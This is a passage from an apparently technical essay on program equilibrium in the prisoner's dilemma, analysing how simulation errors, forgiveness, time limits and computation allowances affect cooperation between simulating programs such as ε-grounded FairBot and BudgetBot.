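No such improvement works for the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it. They also restrict which programs it may run the opponents against, because running an opponent against CliqueBot would reintroduce text comparison. A program's depth is the largest number of nested simulations it starts, which depends on its private random numbers. A program can detect a defection that begins at a certain depth only if its own depth is greater.

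1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that it defects whenever it reaches t.
2. Punishing it by defecting fails, because pirate 1 still earns at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must hire lawyers.
3. Suppose pirate 3 always notices and pirate 2 notices with probability s. Pirate 1 loses 1 when pirate 2 notices and gains an average of at least 3 otherwise, so deterrence requires s ≥ 3(1 − s), or s ≥ 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
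4. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1. By the same argument, deterring this requires pirate 1's program to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, but t was the greatest depth for which that is true.

Full cooperation gives each pirate 10, and the minimax payoff is at most 9, so by Tennenholtz's theorem, programs can sustain it. Three copies of a program that compares texts could do so, but programs that simulate their opponents with only private random numbers cannot.

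### Joint simulation

In all of these games, the designers choose the programs in advance. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers agents that choose their own actions during play. Before two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a device simulates their encounter and shows them both the result. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs.

A single simulation does not produce cooperation. Agents that have watched a simulation know that they are real and that their choices can no longer affect what the other agent does, so they defect regardless of what the simulated agents do.

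The device therefore gives the simulated agents their own joint-simulation device, and the same happens at each level below. Each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance p of failing, say 1%, so the chain eventually ends. Every agent sees the results of all simulations nested below it, if any, but cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. Among agents that see a given number of simulations, a fraction p are real. An agent that defects earns 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection, so both real agents earn 0. Defecting is therefore worth 3p on average and cooperating is worth 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium when p is at most 2/3, the same limit as for ε. At p = 1%, defecting is worth 0.03.

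Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and each later round counts 1 − p times as much as the one before. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply, and some of the equilibria they allow are unfair. For example, one agent could insist that it defects and the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect from then on if the other refuses.

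Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with a shared list as roughly a decentralised version of this device. The main difference is that a committed program follows its rule even if it knows it is not in a simulation, while the agents in a joint simulation are belief-driven and cooperate only because they might be in one. If they could recognise the real encounter, they would defect in it, as they do after a single simulation.

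## Calculate how errors build up in nested simulations

When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the last program in each chain of simulations cooperates, and every program above it copies the action reported to it. A wrong report turns cooperation into defection, which the programs above copy unless a second wrong report turns it back into cooperation. The real program therefore cooperates if its chain contains an even number of wrong reports and defects if the number is odd.

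Little of the literature on simulation helps with this problem. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), which studies games where one player can pay to simulate the other, assumes that simulation is perfectly reliable. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an online post about programs that receive predictions of each other's actions, assumes that the predictions are accurate. Kovařík and colleagues allow a simulation to use a different random draw than the real program uses, but the simulation still shows each action as often as the real program takes it, whereas wrong reports change those frequencies. The calculations below follow from the two instructions of the ε-grounded FairBot, not from any of these works.

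### A chance of error at every level

Assume that

- both players submit the ε-grounded FairBot with the same ε;
- whenever a program runs another, at any level, it has a chance η of receiving the opposite of the action that the other program returned;
- the errors are independent, and equally likely for both actions;
- programs always carry out the action they have chosen and have unlimited time.

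Let p be the probability that FairBot cooperates with its copy. A simulated copy is in the same position as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. The program above it receives a report of cooperation if the copy cooperates and the report is right, or if the copy defects and the report is wrong. The total probability of this is (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), or η + (1 − 2η)p. Since FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the report,

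p = ε + (1 − ε)[η + (1 − 2η)p].

Solving for p gives

p = (ε + η − εη)/(ε + 2η − 2εη).

Each player earns 3p − p = 2p on average. The table shows p for several values of ε and η.

| | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0.5** | 99.9% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| **ε = 0.1** | 99.1% | 92.4% | 67.9% |
| **ε = 0.01** | 91.7% | 66.8% | 52.4% |

With a 1% error rate, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces each player's payoff from 1.85 to 1.34. The reason is that the chains get longer. After n reports, the original cooperation comes through with probability

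½[1 + (1 − 2η)ⁿ].

At η = 0.01, the probability of an even number of errors is 91% after 10 reports and 57% after 99, the average chain length when ε is 0.01. In a very long chain, odd and even numbers of errors are almost equally likely.

The average number of errors in a chain is k = η(1 − ε)/ε, and the formula for p simplifies to (1 + k)/(1 + 2k). For small ε, cooperation therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio η/ε. This is why the table gives about 92% both for ε = 0.1 with η = 0.01 and for ε = 0.01 with η = 0.001.

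When η is small, each player loses about 2η(1 − ε)/ε, so for any fixed ε the loss goes to zero as η does. But if ε is also small, the loss grows quickly with η. At ε = 0.01 it is about 198η, compared with 2η for two CliqueBots that misread each other.

Tit for tat has the same weakness in repeated games. Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, note that it does poorly against a copy of itself when there is noise, because each player answers a mistaken defection with another defection.

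### What happens without ε

The online post *Pavlov Generalizes* explains that NicerBot, the version of this program that consults an oracle, needs ε because without it two NicerBots could settle at any rate of cooperation. If ε and η are both 0, the equation for p becomes p = p, which is true of every rate. If only ε is positive, p is 1, and if only η is positive, p is ½. If both are positive, p is an average of 1 and ½, weighted by ε and 2η(1 − ε) respectively.

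One program in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* relies on the case where ε is zero. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the action it predicts for its opponent and cooperates if it has no prediction, which happens with probability 0. When predictions are accurate, it always cooperates with a copy of itself. If each prediction is wrong with probability η, it cooperates only half the time, however small η is, and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

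### Choosing ε when simulations can fail

A small ε gives FairBot only limited protection from DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot either outright or because it misreads a defection, so its expected loss is ε + (1 − ε)η. If η is 0.01, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces this loss from 0.020 to 0.011, but it also reduces cooperation between two FairBots from 67% to 52%, which lowers each one's payoff by 0.29.

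The best ε depends on how often the program meets defectors. Suppose half its opponents are FairBots with the same ε and half are DefectBots. Compared with earning 2 from every FairBot and 0 from every DefectBot, its average loss per encounter is

½[ε + (1 − ε)η] + (1 − p).

At η = 0.01, this is lowest when ε is about 12%. The program then earns 1.88 from each FairBot and −0.13 from each DefectBot. For small η, the best ε is close to √(2η), so making simulations a hundred times more accurate lowers it only about tenfold.

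### Errors in one direction

Some faults can only turn cooperation into defection. BudgetBot, a program in the online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, runs its opponent for up to a second and defects if it gets no answer. Suppose each program misreads cooperation with probability η but never misreads defection. Then p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − η)p, which gives

p = ε/(ε + η − εη) = 1/(1 + k).

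A second error can no longer cancel the first, so one error anywhere in the chain makes the real program defect. At ε = 0.01, two FairBots cooperate 50% of the time if η is 0.01 and 9% of the time if η is 0.1. The rate of cooperation falls towards 0 as ε does.

The opposite error, misreading a defection as cooperation, does no harm between two FairBots, because both always cooperate and there is no defection to misread. It does benefit DefectBot, as if ε had risen to ε + (1 − ε)η. The two FairBots remain in equilibrium as long as this combined probability is at most 2/3. A designer therefore has reason to treat an ambiguous result as cooperation, provided this doesn't happen too often.

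### Where the error occurs

So far, every program in the chain has been prone to error. Suppose instead that a reliable machine runs all the nested simulations, and only the real program sometimes misreads the final result. The simulated programs then always cooperate, and the real program cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)η. If ε and η are both 0.01, the real program cooperates 99% of the time, compared with 67% when every program is prone to error.

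This arrangement has a serious flaw, because errors now occur only in the real encounter. Player 1 can submit a program that runs CooperateBot 500 times, defects if any run returns a defection, and otherwise cooperates. In a simulation every result is correct, so the program cooperates. In the real encounter at least one run returns an error with probability 99.3%, so the program nearly always defects. Player 2's FairBot simulates a cooperative program and cooperates 99% of the time, and player 1 earns about 2.96. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* lists this problem among the limits of its approach, which works only if simulated agents cannot tell that they are in a simulation. If errors are equally common at every level, agents cannot use them to tell whether they are being simulated.

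An error in the copy of the opponent's program has a different effect. Suppose player 1's copy of player 2's program has a probability η of being damaged before play begins, and every simulation in player 1's chain uses that copy. With probability 1 − η the copy is intact and the chain ends in cooperation, so player 1's program cooperates with at least that probability, whatever ε is. If the damage makes the copy always defect, the program cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)η, the same as when only the final reading can be wrong. If the damage instead reverses each action the copy returns, a damaged chain still produces cooperation about half the time, so the program cooperates 99.5% of the time at ε = η = 0.01.

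The result is much worse if each program makes a new copy for the next simulation. A single damaged copy that always defects makes the whole chain end in defection, and the rate of cooperation falls to 50%, as it does when programs misread only cooperation. Making one copy and reusing it is therefore safer, although a program with a damaged copy cannot detect the fault by running it again.

Some programs could avoid running the chain of simulations. Oesterheld suggests in the interview with Filan that a clever compiler could analyse two ε-grounded FairBots before running them. It would find that the chain starts with "cooperate" and that every later step leaves the action unchanged, so the program could cooperate at once. Oesterheld proposes this to save time, but it would also replace many chances of error with a single chance of misidentifying the opponent.

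### Programs that examine a longer history

Cooper and colleagues designed programs that share a random list and can look at every earlier round, which gives them more results to misread. Suppose two of these programs play grim trigger, so that each defects if it finds any defection in the simulated history, and that they misread cooperation as defection with probability 0.01 but never misread defection.

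With five earlier rounds, a program that recomputes everything makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 calls. It cooperates only if it reads every result correctly, which has probability 0.99²⁴², or about 9%. If it stores its results, it needs only ten calls, two for each round, and cooperates 90% of the time. Cooper and colleagues introduced storage to shorten the running time, but here it also prevents most of the damage from errors.

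Even with storage, grim trigger does worse than copying. Averaged over the possible numbers of rounds, it cooperates with probability

ε/[1 − (1 − ε)(1 − η)²].

At ε = η = 0.01, this is 34%, compared with 50% for two ε-grounded FairBots that make the same kind of error. Grim trigger can misread two results in each round, while FairBot can misread only one.

### Whether players would keep the program

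Return to errors in both directions at every level. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with probability c against FairBot. Player 1 then earns

3{ε + (1 − ε)[η + (1 − 2η)c]} − c.

This rises with c as long as (1 − ε)(1 − 2η) is above 1/3. At ε = 0.1, defecting against FairBot is therefore better only when the error rate η is above about 31%.

Player 1 now does best with c = 1, but FairBot no longer achieves this against its copy. CooperateBot does, because it runs no simulations and so never acts on a wrong report. CooperateBot earns 2 − 3(1 − ε)η against FairBot.

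| ε | η | FairBot against FairBot | CooperateBot against FairBot | DefectBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.06 |

Whenever η is above 0 and cooperation is beneficial, either player can gain by switching from FairBot to CooperateBot. Two FairBots are therefore no longer in exact equilibrium, even though the payoff falls only gradually. The first switch makes both players cooperate more, but CooperateBot has no protection against defection, so the other player can then earn 3 by switching to DefectBot.

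A player can also gain from a smaller change in the same direction. According to Oesterheld, two FairBots with accurate simulations cooperate even if one of them always simulates. With errors, that arrangement lowers their payoffs. For example, when η = 0.01, if player 1 always simulates and player 2 uses ε = 0.1, they earn 1.74 and 1.72 respectively. Player 1 would earn 1.85 by also using ε = 0.1, and its payoff would keep rising with ε up to ε = 1, where its program is CooperateBot.

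*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out that NicerBot is not a best response to itself either. NicerBot cooperates with the probability it expects from its opponent, plus ε. If the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε, NicerBot still cooperates fully, and the opponent earns 2 + ε. NicerBot therefore rewards opponents for cooperating slightly less than its copy would, whereas the error-prone FairBot rewards them for cooperating more.

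The loss of equilibrium matters more when the gain from switching to CooperateBot is larger. For a fixed ε, this gain approaches zero as η does. At ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001 it is 0.015, which may be too small to justify rewriting a program. At ε = η = 0.01 it is 0.63.

The collapse has one exception, when (1 − ε)(1 − 2η) is exactly 1/3. Player 1 then earns the same whatever c is, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. At η = 0.01, this requires an ε of about 66%, and the players earn 1.99 each. But DefectBot also earns 1.99 against this FairBot, and if the true error rate is slightly above 1%, DefectBot earns more than FairBot does.

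## Correct for misreading with methods from repeated games

When two ε-grounded FairBots sometimes misread each other, their mistakes travel up the chain of simulations, and either designer can gain by switching to CooperateBot. Game theorists had already found both problems in repeated games where players cannot see each other's moves clearly. One of their remedies, forgiving some of the defections a player sees, also works for simulating programs, but it leaves designers with no positive reason to keep the program.

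### Levels as rounds

Oesterheld turned strategies for repeated games into programs, and the same correspondence covers mistakes.

| Repeated game | Chain of simulations |
|---|---|
| First round | The innermost program, which cooperates without simulating |
| Each later round | The next program out |
| Last round | The real encounter |
| Chance that play stops after a round | ε |
| What a player sees of the other's last move | The report from the simulation |
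| Chance of seeing it wrongly | η |

### Public and private signals

*Monitoring* is what players learn about each other's past moves. It is *public* if everyone sees the same signal and *private* if each player may see a different one.

Green and Porter (1984) studied public monitoring among firms that secretly choose how much to produce and then all see the same market price. A low price may mean that a firm has broken an agreement to restrict output, or only that demand was weak. In equilibrium every firm keeps to the agreement, but the firms still punish one another when weak demand makes the price very low.

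Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calculates the cost of such mistakes for the prisoner's dilemma used here. Both players see one signal, which is good with probability P if both cooperate and with a lower probability Q if one defects. If they defect forever after the first bad signal, very patient players average close to 0, because a bad signal eventually comes. They do better by ignoring most bad signals. When both players always act alike, the highest equilibrium payoff is

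2 − (1 − P)/(P − Q),

which is 1.99 if P = 0.99 and Q = 0.01. More patience does not raise it. Defecting gains a player 1 and makes a bad signal more likely by P − Q, so a bad signal must cost the player at least 1/(P − Q). Players who always cooperate still pay that cost with probability 1 − P.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) found conditions under which patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss. The public signal must carry enough information to distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. A punishment can then transfer future payoff from the suspected player to the other instead of destroying it. Under these conditions, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minimax. Wolitzky's single signal does not meet them, because a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both players.

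Misreading is private, in that when player 1's program reads a defection, player 2's program does not learn of it. *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) shows why this is harder to correct for than misreading both players can see. In its example, two traders exchange lychees for mangoes twice. Each can send good or bad fruit, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. The traders would like to send good fruit the first time and refuse the second trade if bad fruit arrives. If both can see what arrived at each end, this is an equilibrium, and the loss from spoilage shrinks as spoilage becomes rarer.

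Now suppose each trader sees only the fruit they receive. A trader who is sure that the other sent good fruit must blame a bad delivery on spoilage. The other trader has probably received good fruit and expects to trade again, so refusing would only lose a profitable trade. The first trader therefore ignores the bad fruit. Without the threat of refusal, neither trader has a reason to send good fruit.

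The same reasoning explains why CooperateBot earns more than FairBot against an error-prone FairBot. A player who knows that the opponent is FairBot knows that any reported defection began with a mistake, so defecting in response only gives the opponent more defections to copy.

### Folk theorems for private signals

The traders can recover some cooperation if each randomly sends bad fruit on purpose some of the time. A bad delivery then becomes evidence of cheating, which gives the other trader a reason to respond. But this wastes some of the gains from trade, and the waste does not disappear as spoilage becomes rare unless the traders can coordinate on a random event that both observe.

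*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki 1999, published in 2002) gives a better way to randomise when the game has no fixed end. Each player's strategy makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever either has seen. A player then loses nothing by punishing, and doesn't need to work out what the other knows. If the players are patient and their signals accurate enough, these equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff.

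Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, called equilibria of this kind *belief-free* because a player's best reply does not depend on beliefs about the other player's signals. They found that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable, because in most other games belief-free equilibria cannot reach all the payoffs given by a folk theorem, even as the noise approaches zero.

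Later theorems allow less accurate signals. *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) proves a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with signals of any accuracy, provided the players are patient and their errors are independent. The strategies add a review phase, in which players collect many signals before they judge each other. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) extends the result to almost all two-player games, without communication or shared random numbers. The extension requires each player's signal to have enough possible values, and a report that shows only "cooperated" or "defected" may have too few.

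### Generous tit for tat

After one mistake, two players using tit for tat retaliate against each other for a long time, because each keeps copying the other's last move. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that tit for tat cannot correct errors when players take turns to move, as they do in a chain of simulations. Tit for tat also no longer guarantees that both players earn the same in the long run when they misread each other's moves, according to *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019).

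*Generous tit for tat* responds to cooperation with cooperation, and to a defection by still cooperating with probability g. A higher g ends feuds sooner but deters defection less. With the payoffs used here, g can be as high as 2/3 in a long game without errors before defection becomes profitable. At that value, defecting raises an opponent's payoff by 1 but has a one in three chance of provoking a defection that lowers it by 3, so the opponent gains nothing on average.

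### A FairBot that forgives

The corresponding program has three instructions:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent, and cooperate if the report is "cooperate".
3. If the report is "defect", cooperate with probability g and otherwise defect.

Assume errors in both directions at every level, as before. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, the report is "defect" with probability (1 − η) − (1 − 2η)c. The forgiving program defects only if it simulates, receives that report and does not forgive, so it defects with probability

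(1 − ε)(1 − g)[(1 − η) − (1 − 2η)c].

The opponent earns 3 times the forgiving program's probability of cooperating, minus c:

3 − 3(1 − ε)(1 − g)(1 − η) + [3(1 − ε)(1 − g)(1 − 2η) − 1]c.

The opponent's own cooperation stops mattering to it when the last bracket is zero, which requires

g = 1 − 1/[3(1 − ε)(1 − 2η)].

Every opposing program then earns

3 − (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) = 2 − η/(1 − 2η).

Since no program can earn more than this, two copies of the forgiving program are in equilibrium. Copies that cooperate with probability p earn 2p each, so they defect with probability

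1 − p = η/[2(1 − 2η)].

This is about 0.5% at η = 0.01 and 6% at η = 0.1, whatever ε is.

| ε | η | g | Payoff of two forgiving programs | Payoff of two ordinary FairBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.99 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.88 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.88 | 1.05 |

Long chains no longer do harm because the effect of a mistake shrinks at each step up the chain. With this g, if a simulated program's probability of defecting rises, the probability for the program above it rises by only a third as much, and for the next one by a ninth as much. For small η, each player loses about η, half of what two CliqueBots each lose when they misread each other at the same rate.

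The formula works only if g is not negative. This limits η to about 31% at ε = 0.1, and to no more than a third even when ε is very small. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021) derived the same limits for repeated games in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*. They studied strategies that fix the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does, in a game with payoffs half as large as here. At an error rate of 10%, such strategies exist only if play continues after each round with probability at least 0.4167, and they can give the opponent at most 0.9375. Doubling this to match the payoffs here gives 1.875, which is the forgiving program's payoff. Without errors, the minimum probability of continuing is 1/3, a result already in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017). This corresponds to the limit of 2/3 on ε for ordinary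 FairBots.

The payoff also equals Wolitzky's limit when P = 1 − η and Q = η, for the same reason. A bad report deters defection only if it lowers the opponent's payoff by at least 1/(1 − 2η), and an opponent that always cooperates still gets a bad report with probability η.

This program is simpler if it decides whether to forgive before it simulates. When it is going to forgive, it can skip the simulation, because the report would make no difference. It is then an ordinary FairBot with a larger ε of 1 − 1/[3(1 − 2η)], the exceptional value at which error-prone FairBots were already in exact equilibrium. Its chains of simulations are also much shorter. Forgiveness therefore helps only if the designer can't change ε.

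### Deterring defection with a margin

DefectBot also earns 1.99 against the forgiving program at η = 0.01. A player who switches to DefectBot therefore loses nothing, so the equilibrium is weak. After such a switch, the other player's program cooperates about 66% of the time and earns −0.66.

*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that this indifference makes belief-free cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unstable when players can copy successful strategies. The forgiving program has the same weakness. DefectBot and the forgiving program earn the same against forgiving programs, but against DefectBot, DefectBot earns 0 and the forgiving program earns −0.66. Once a few players use DefectBot, it earns more on average than the forgiving program and can take over the population.

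The designer must also know the error rate. If g is set for an error rate of 1% but the true rate is 2%, DefectBot earns 0.02 more than CooperateBot. If the true rate is 0.5%, CooperateBot earns 0.01 more. A wrong estimate of the payoffs has a similar effect. If cooperation gives the other player only 2.9, DefectBot earns 0.03 more.

A designer can allow for such mistakes by forgiving less. The table shows what happens at ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01. Its last column gives the highest error rate at which opponents still do at least as well by cooperating.

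| g | Program against its copy | CooperateBot against the program | DefectBot against the program | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.847 | 1.973 | 0.327 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 1.960 | 1.980 | 0.995 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.984 | 1.987 | 1.664 | 13% |
| 0.62 | 1.990 | 1.990 | 1.990 | 1% |

Lowering g from 0.62 to 0.5 reduces each player's payoff by only 0.006 and makes defection clearly unprofitable, even if the true error rate is several times the estimate. DefectBots would earn more than this program only if they made up more than a third of the population. The two copies are no longer in exact equilibrium, because a player gains 0.003 by switching to CooperateBot. One designer might ignore so small a gain, but if about a quarter of the players switched, DefectBot would earn the most.

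### Small private differences in payoffs

The exact equilibrium also assumes that cooperating costs every player exactly 1. Suppose instead that the cost varies slightly between players and each player knows only their own. Against the forgiving program, a player with a cost of 1.01 does best by submitting DefectBot, and one with a cost of 0.99 does best by submitting CooperateBot. Only a player whose cost is exactly 1 is willing to submit a program that responds to what it reads, and almost no player has that cost.

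Small differences of this kind usually do no harm to equilibria in which players randomise. In 1973 John Harsanyi showed that such differences can replace randomisation. Each player strictly prefers one action, but the others don't know which, and the actions still occur in roughly the right proportions. Game theorists call this *purification*. It fails here because each program must also cooperate less often after it reads a defection, and no player with a strict preference wants to do that.

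Barton (2026) proves in *(Ab)using Indifference* that, in general, players with private preferences do not act on private information that has no bearing on those preferences. If their signals are noisy and independent, the only belief-free equilibria left are those in which players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means they always defect.

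In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) tested Ely and Välimäki's strategies with one period of memory, in a game where players see each other's moves perfectly. They gave each player a small private change in payoffs in every period. For almost every distribution of these changes, no equilibrium with one period of memory comes close to the original one. Equilibria survive the changes if memory is unlimited and players randomise after every history. The forgiving program remembers only one move and always cooperates after a report of cooperation, so it meets neither condition.

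Barton's result does not apply if players can learn something from a signal that affects their choice. They can learn this from a report of defection if some opponents really are DefectBots, because cooperating with a DefectBot loses 1 and gains nothing. Suppose the other opponents are ordinary FairBots, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 throughout. If DefectBots make up more than about 12% of opponents, a program that acts on a single report earns strictly more by defecting after a reported defection than by forgiving it. Slightly different payoffs would not change that, but the FairBots still lose 0.15 each when they meet.

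Another option is to correlate the players' errors. Heller notes that cooperation can be stable if the signals are correlated closely enough. If one device ran the simulations and sent both programs the same report, including any mistakes, the monitoring would be public and each program would have access to what the other had read.

### Where the analogy fails

Players in a repeated game receive payoffs in every round, but programs receive them only in the real encounter. This doesn't affect the averages, because each level of the chain is the real one with the same probability that the corresponding round is the last. But it prevents programs from compensating a player punished by mistake. In one of Wolitzky's examples, each player's action produces a separate public signal, and a player with a bad signal pays the other 1/(P − Q). The payments cancel on average, so both players earn the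 full 2. Players make these payments because refusing would end cooperation in later rounds. Programs don't have this incentive, because no rounds follow the real encounter.

The ε-grounded programs also see only one move, so they cannot use Matsushima's reviews. Cooper and colleagues' programs with shared random numbers can look at a whole history, but this gives them more results to misread.

Communication could let players coordinate their punishments. According to Bhaskar and van Damme, work by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima establishes folk theorems for infinitely repeated games in which players announce what they saw. A simulated program returns only an action, so it can't report what it read. Messages before the real encounter might help, but only if the programs have a reason to be honest. The fruit traders have no such reason. A trader who complained about bad fruit would also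 lose the second trade, so both would stay silent.

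## Set time limits and account for the cost of simulation

The forgiving program, like every simulating program so far, had unlimited time and ran its opponent for free. Real programs have deadlines, so they can't finish simulating some opponents. Computing power also costs money, which gives players a reason not to simulate.

### Why a time limit is a partial view

Suppose player 2's program runs its opponent for at most a million steps. It can distinguish opponents that finish in time, but it gets no information about the action of a slower one. A transparency map like the one Duclaux and colleagues use would produce the same belief for every slow program. If player 1 submits a program that runs for two million steps and then cooperates, changing its last instruction to "defect" is an undetectable deviation that raises player 1's payoff by 1. Players therefore have no reason to cooperate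 if their programs are too slow to read, though the incentives for players with fast programs are unchanged.

The damage depends on how often friendly programs run out of time, and on what a program does when it gets no answer.

### How many levels to allow

Two ε-grounded FairBots can each run a chain of at most n programs, counting the real one as the first. If none of the n programs cooperates immediately, time runs out and the real program defects. This happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so each player earns 2 − 2(1 − ε)ⁿ on average. The table shows how often time runs out.

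| Programs allowed in the chain | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 44 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 459 | almost never | 1.0% |

To keep failures below 1%, a designer must allow 44 levels of simulation at ε = 0.1 and 459 at ε = 0.01. The average chain contains 10 programs at ε = 0.1 and 100 at ε = 0.01, but a limit set at the average fails more than a third of the time. Adding 22 levels at ε = 0.1, or 229 at ε = 0.01, makes failures ten times rarer, so lowering the limit weakens the guarantee gradually.

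A designer who can't run more levels can raise ε instead. With ten levels, setting ε to 0.37 reduces failures to 1%, but DefectBot then earns 1.11 against FairBot, compared with 0.30 at ε = 0.1.

Like the one-sided errors considered earlier, a timeout turns cooperation into defection and has the same effect on incentives. CooperateBot answers immediately, so it never causes a timeout and earns the full 2 against FairBot. At ε = 0.1 and 44 levels, a player would gain about 0.02 by switching to CooperateBot.

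### When time runs out

BudgetBot, a program from the August 2026 post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, has a one-second time limit and never cooperates without simulating its opponent. Two BudgetBots therefore simulate each other until time runs out, and then both defect.

BudgetBot does better against an ε-grounded FairBot, but only the FairBots can end the chain of simulations. If one second is enough to simulate a chain of 44 programs, 22 of them are FairBots, and at ε = 0.1 BudgetBot runs out of time in 9.8% of encounters. FairBot, which simulates BudgetBot, defects in 8.9%. BudgetBot's player earns 1.83 and FairBot's earns 1.79, compared with 1.98 each for two FairBots with the same limit. The post's author notes that any program with limited resources can fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses. A proof search, for example, can stop before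 it finds a proof.

Defecting after a timeout at least gives opponents no reason to stall. If a program cooperates after a timeout instead, a player can earn 3 against it by submitting a program that waits until the limit has passed and then defects. Two programs that cooperate when they get no answer always cooperate with each other, even at ε = 0, but that guarantee is lost once either player switches to a stalling program.

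An overall deadline doesn't prevent this. Filan recalls a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold that disqualified programs for running too long. A program that simulates its opponent in such a tournament must stop the simulation a little early to leave itself time to answer, and the opponent can answer between that point and the deadline.

A compromise is to cooperate after some timeouts. If FairBot has an ε of 0.1 and cooperates after 60% of timeouts, a slow program that defects earns 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. With a limit of 44 levels, two such FairBots earn 1.99 each, so stalling earns less. But a slow program that cooperates earns only 0.92. The compromise makes FairBot cooperate more often with all slow programs, but it gives their authors no reason to make them cooperate.

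Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and their impossibility proof excludes programs that deliberately fail to halt. Their folk theorems therefore don't show that a program with a deadline is safe from stalling.

### Unequal limits

Suppose both players use ε = 0.1, but player 1's program can run a chain of 44 programs and player 2's can run only ten. When player 1's program simulates player 2's, the simulated copy defects if it reaches its ten-program limit, and player 1's program copies the defection. Player 1's program defects 31% of the time and player 2's defects 35%, so player 1 earns 1.27 and player 2 earns 1.41.

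Player 1 gains almost nothing from its extra time here and gets a lower payoff than player 2, which caused the failures. Player 2 has a reason to fix them, though, since a limit of 44 would raise its payoff to 1.98. Proof-based FairBots with unequal limits avoid this problem once both limits are long enough.

### An allowance for nested calls

A reader of the post suggested giving each program an allowance of computation, called "gas". A program that simulates another gives it part of the allowance, and the simulated program can pass on part of its share. The total work can't exceed the original allowance, even if each program simulates several others. In a three-player game where every program uses one unit and simulates both opponents, 1,023 units cover ten levels, and each further level roughly doubles the requirement.

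A larger allowance won't restore cooperation in that game. At ε = 0.1, such a program halts by itself only one time in nine and would use up any allowance the other eight times. The outcome of most encounters therefore depends on what the programs do when the allowance runs out.

The allowance also creates a loophole if programs can check how much they have left. The real program starts with the full amount, and simulated programs have less. A player can therefore submit a program that defects when it has the full amount and cooperates otherwise. FairBot's simulations of this program always return cooperation, so FairBot cooperates and the program earns 3 by defecting.

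Randomising the starting amount closes the loophole. For example, the device that runs the programs could start with one unit and keep adding more, continuing each time with probability 1 − ε. If each simulation receives one unit less than the program that runs it, a program has a chance ε of being the real one whatever amount it sees, so it can't use the amount to work out whether it is being simulated. The random lists that Cooper and colleagues use work in much the same way.

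### Analysing the recursion instead of running it

Filan finds it wasteful that two FairBots with a small ε simulate each other so many times, when the proof that two proof-based FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld's proposed compiler would recognise the pattern and skip the simulations. For strategies more complicated than copying, it could draw the number of levels at random from the right distribution, take the innermost program's opening action, and apply each player's response in turn. This replaces a nested run of whole programs with one short step per level. But the compiler would recognise only particular patterns and would have to run any other opponent in full.

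A shortcut that avoids simulation can fail against BudgetBot. The post describes an inspector that edits its opponent's code, replacing any simulation of the inspector with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited program can still defect. The edited BudgetBot has nothing slow to run, so it passes and the inspector cooperates. But the real BudgetBot still has to run the inspector, and if that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and the inspector's player earns −1. An analysis therefore has to include the opponent's time limit and computer speed as well as its rule.

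### Charging for time

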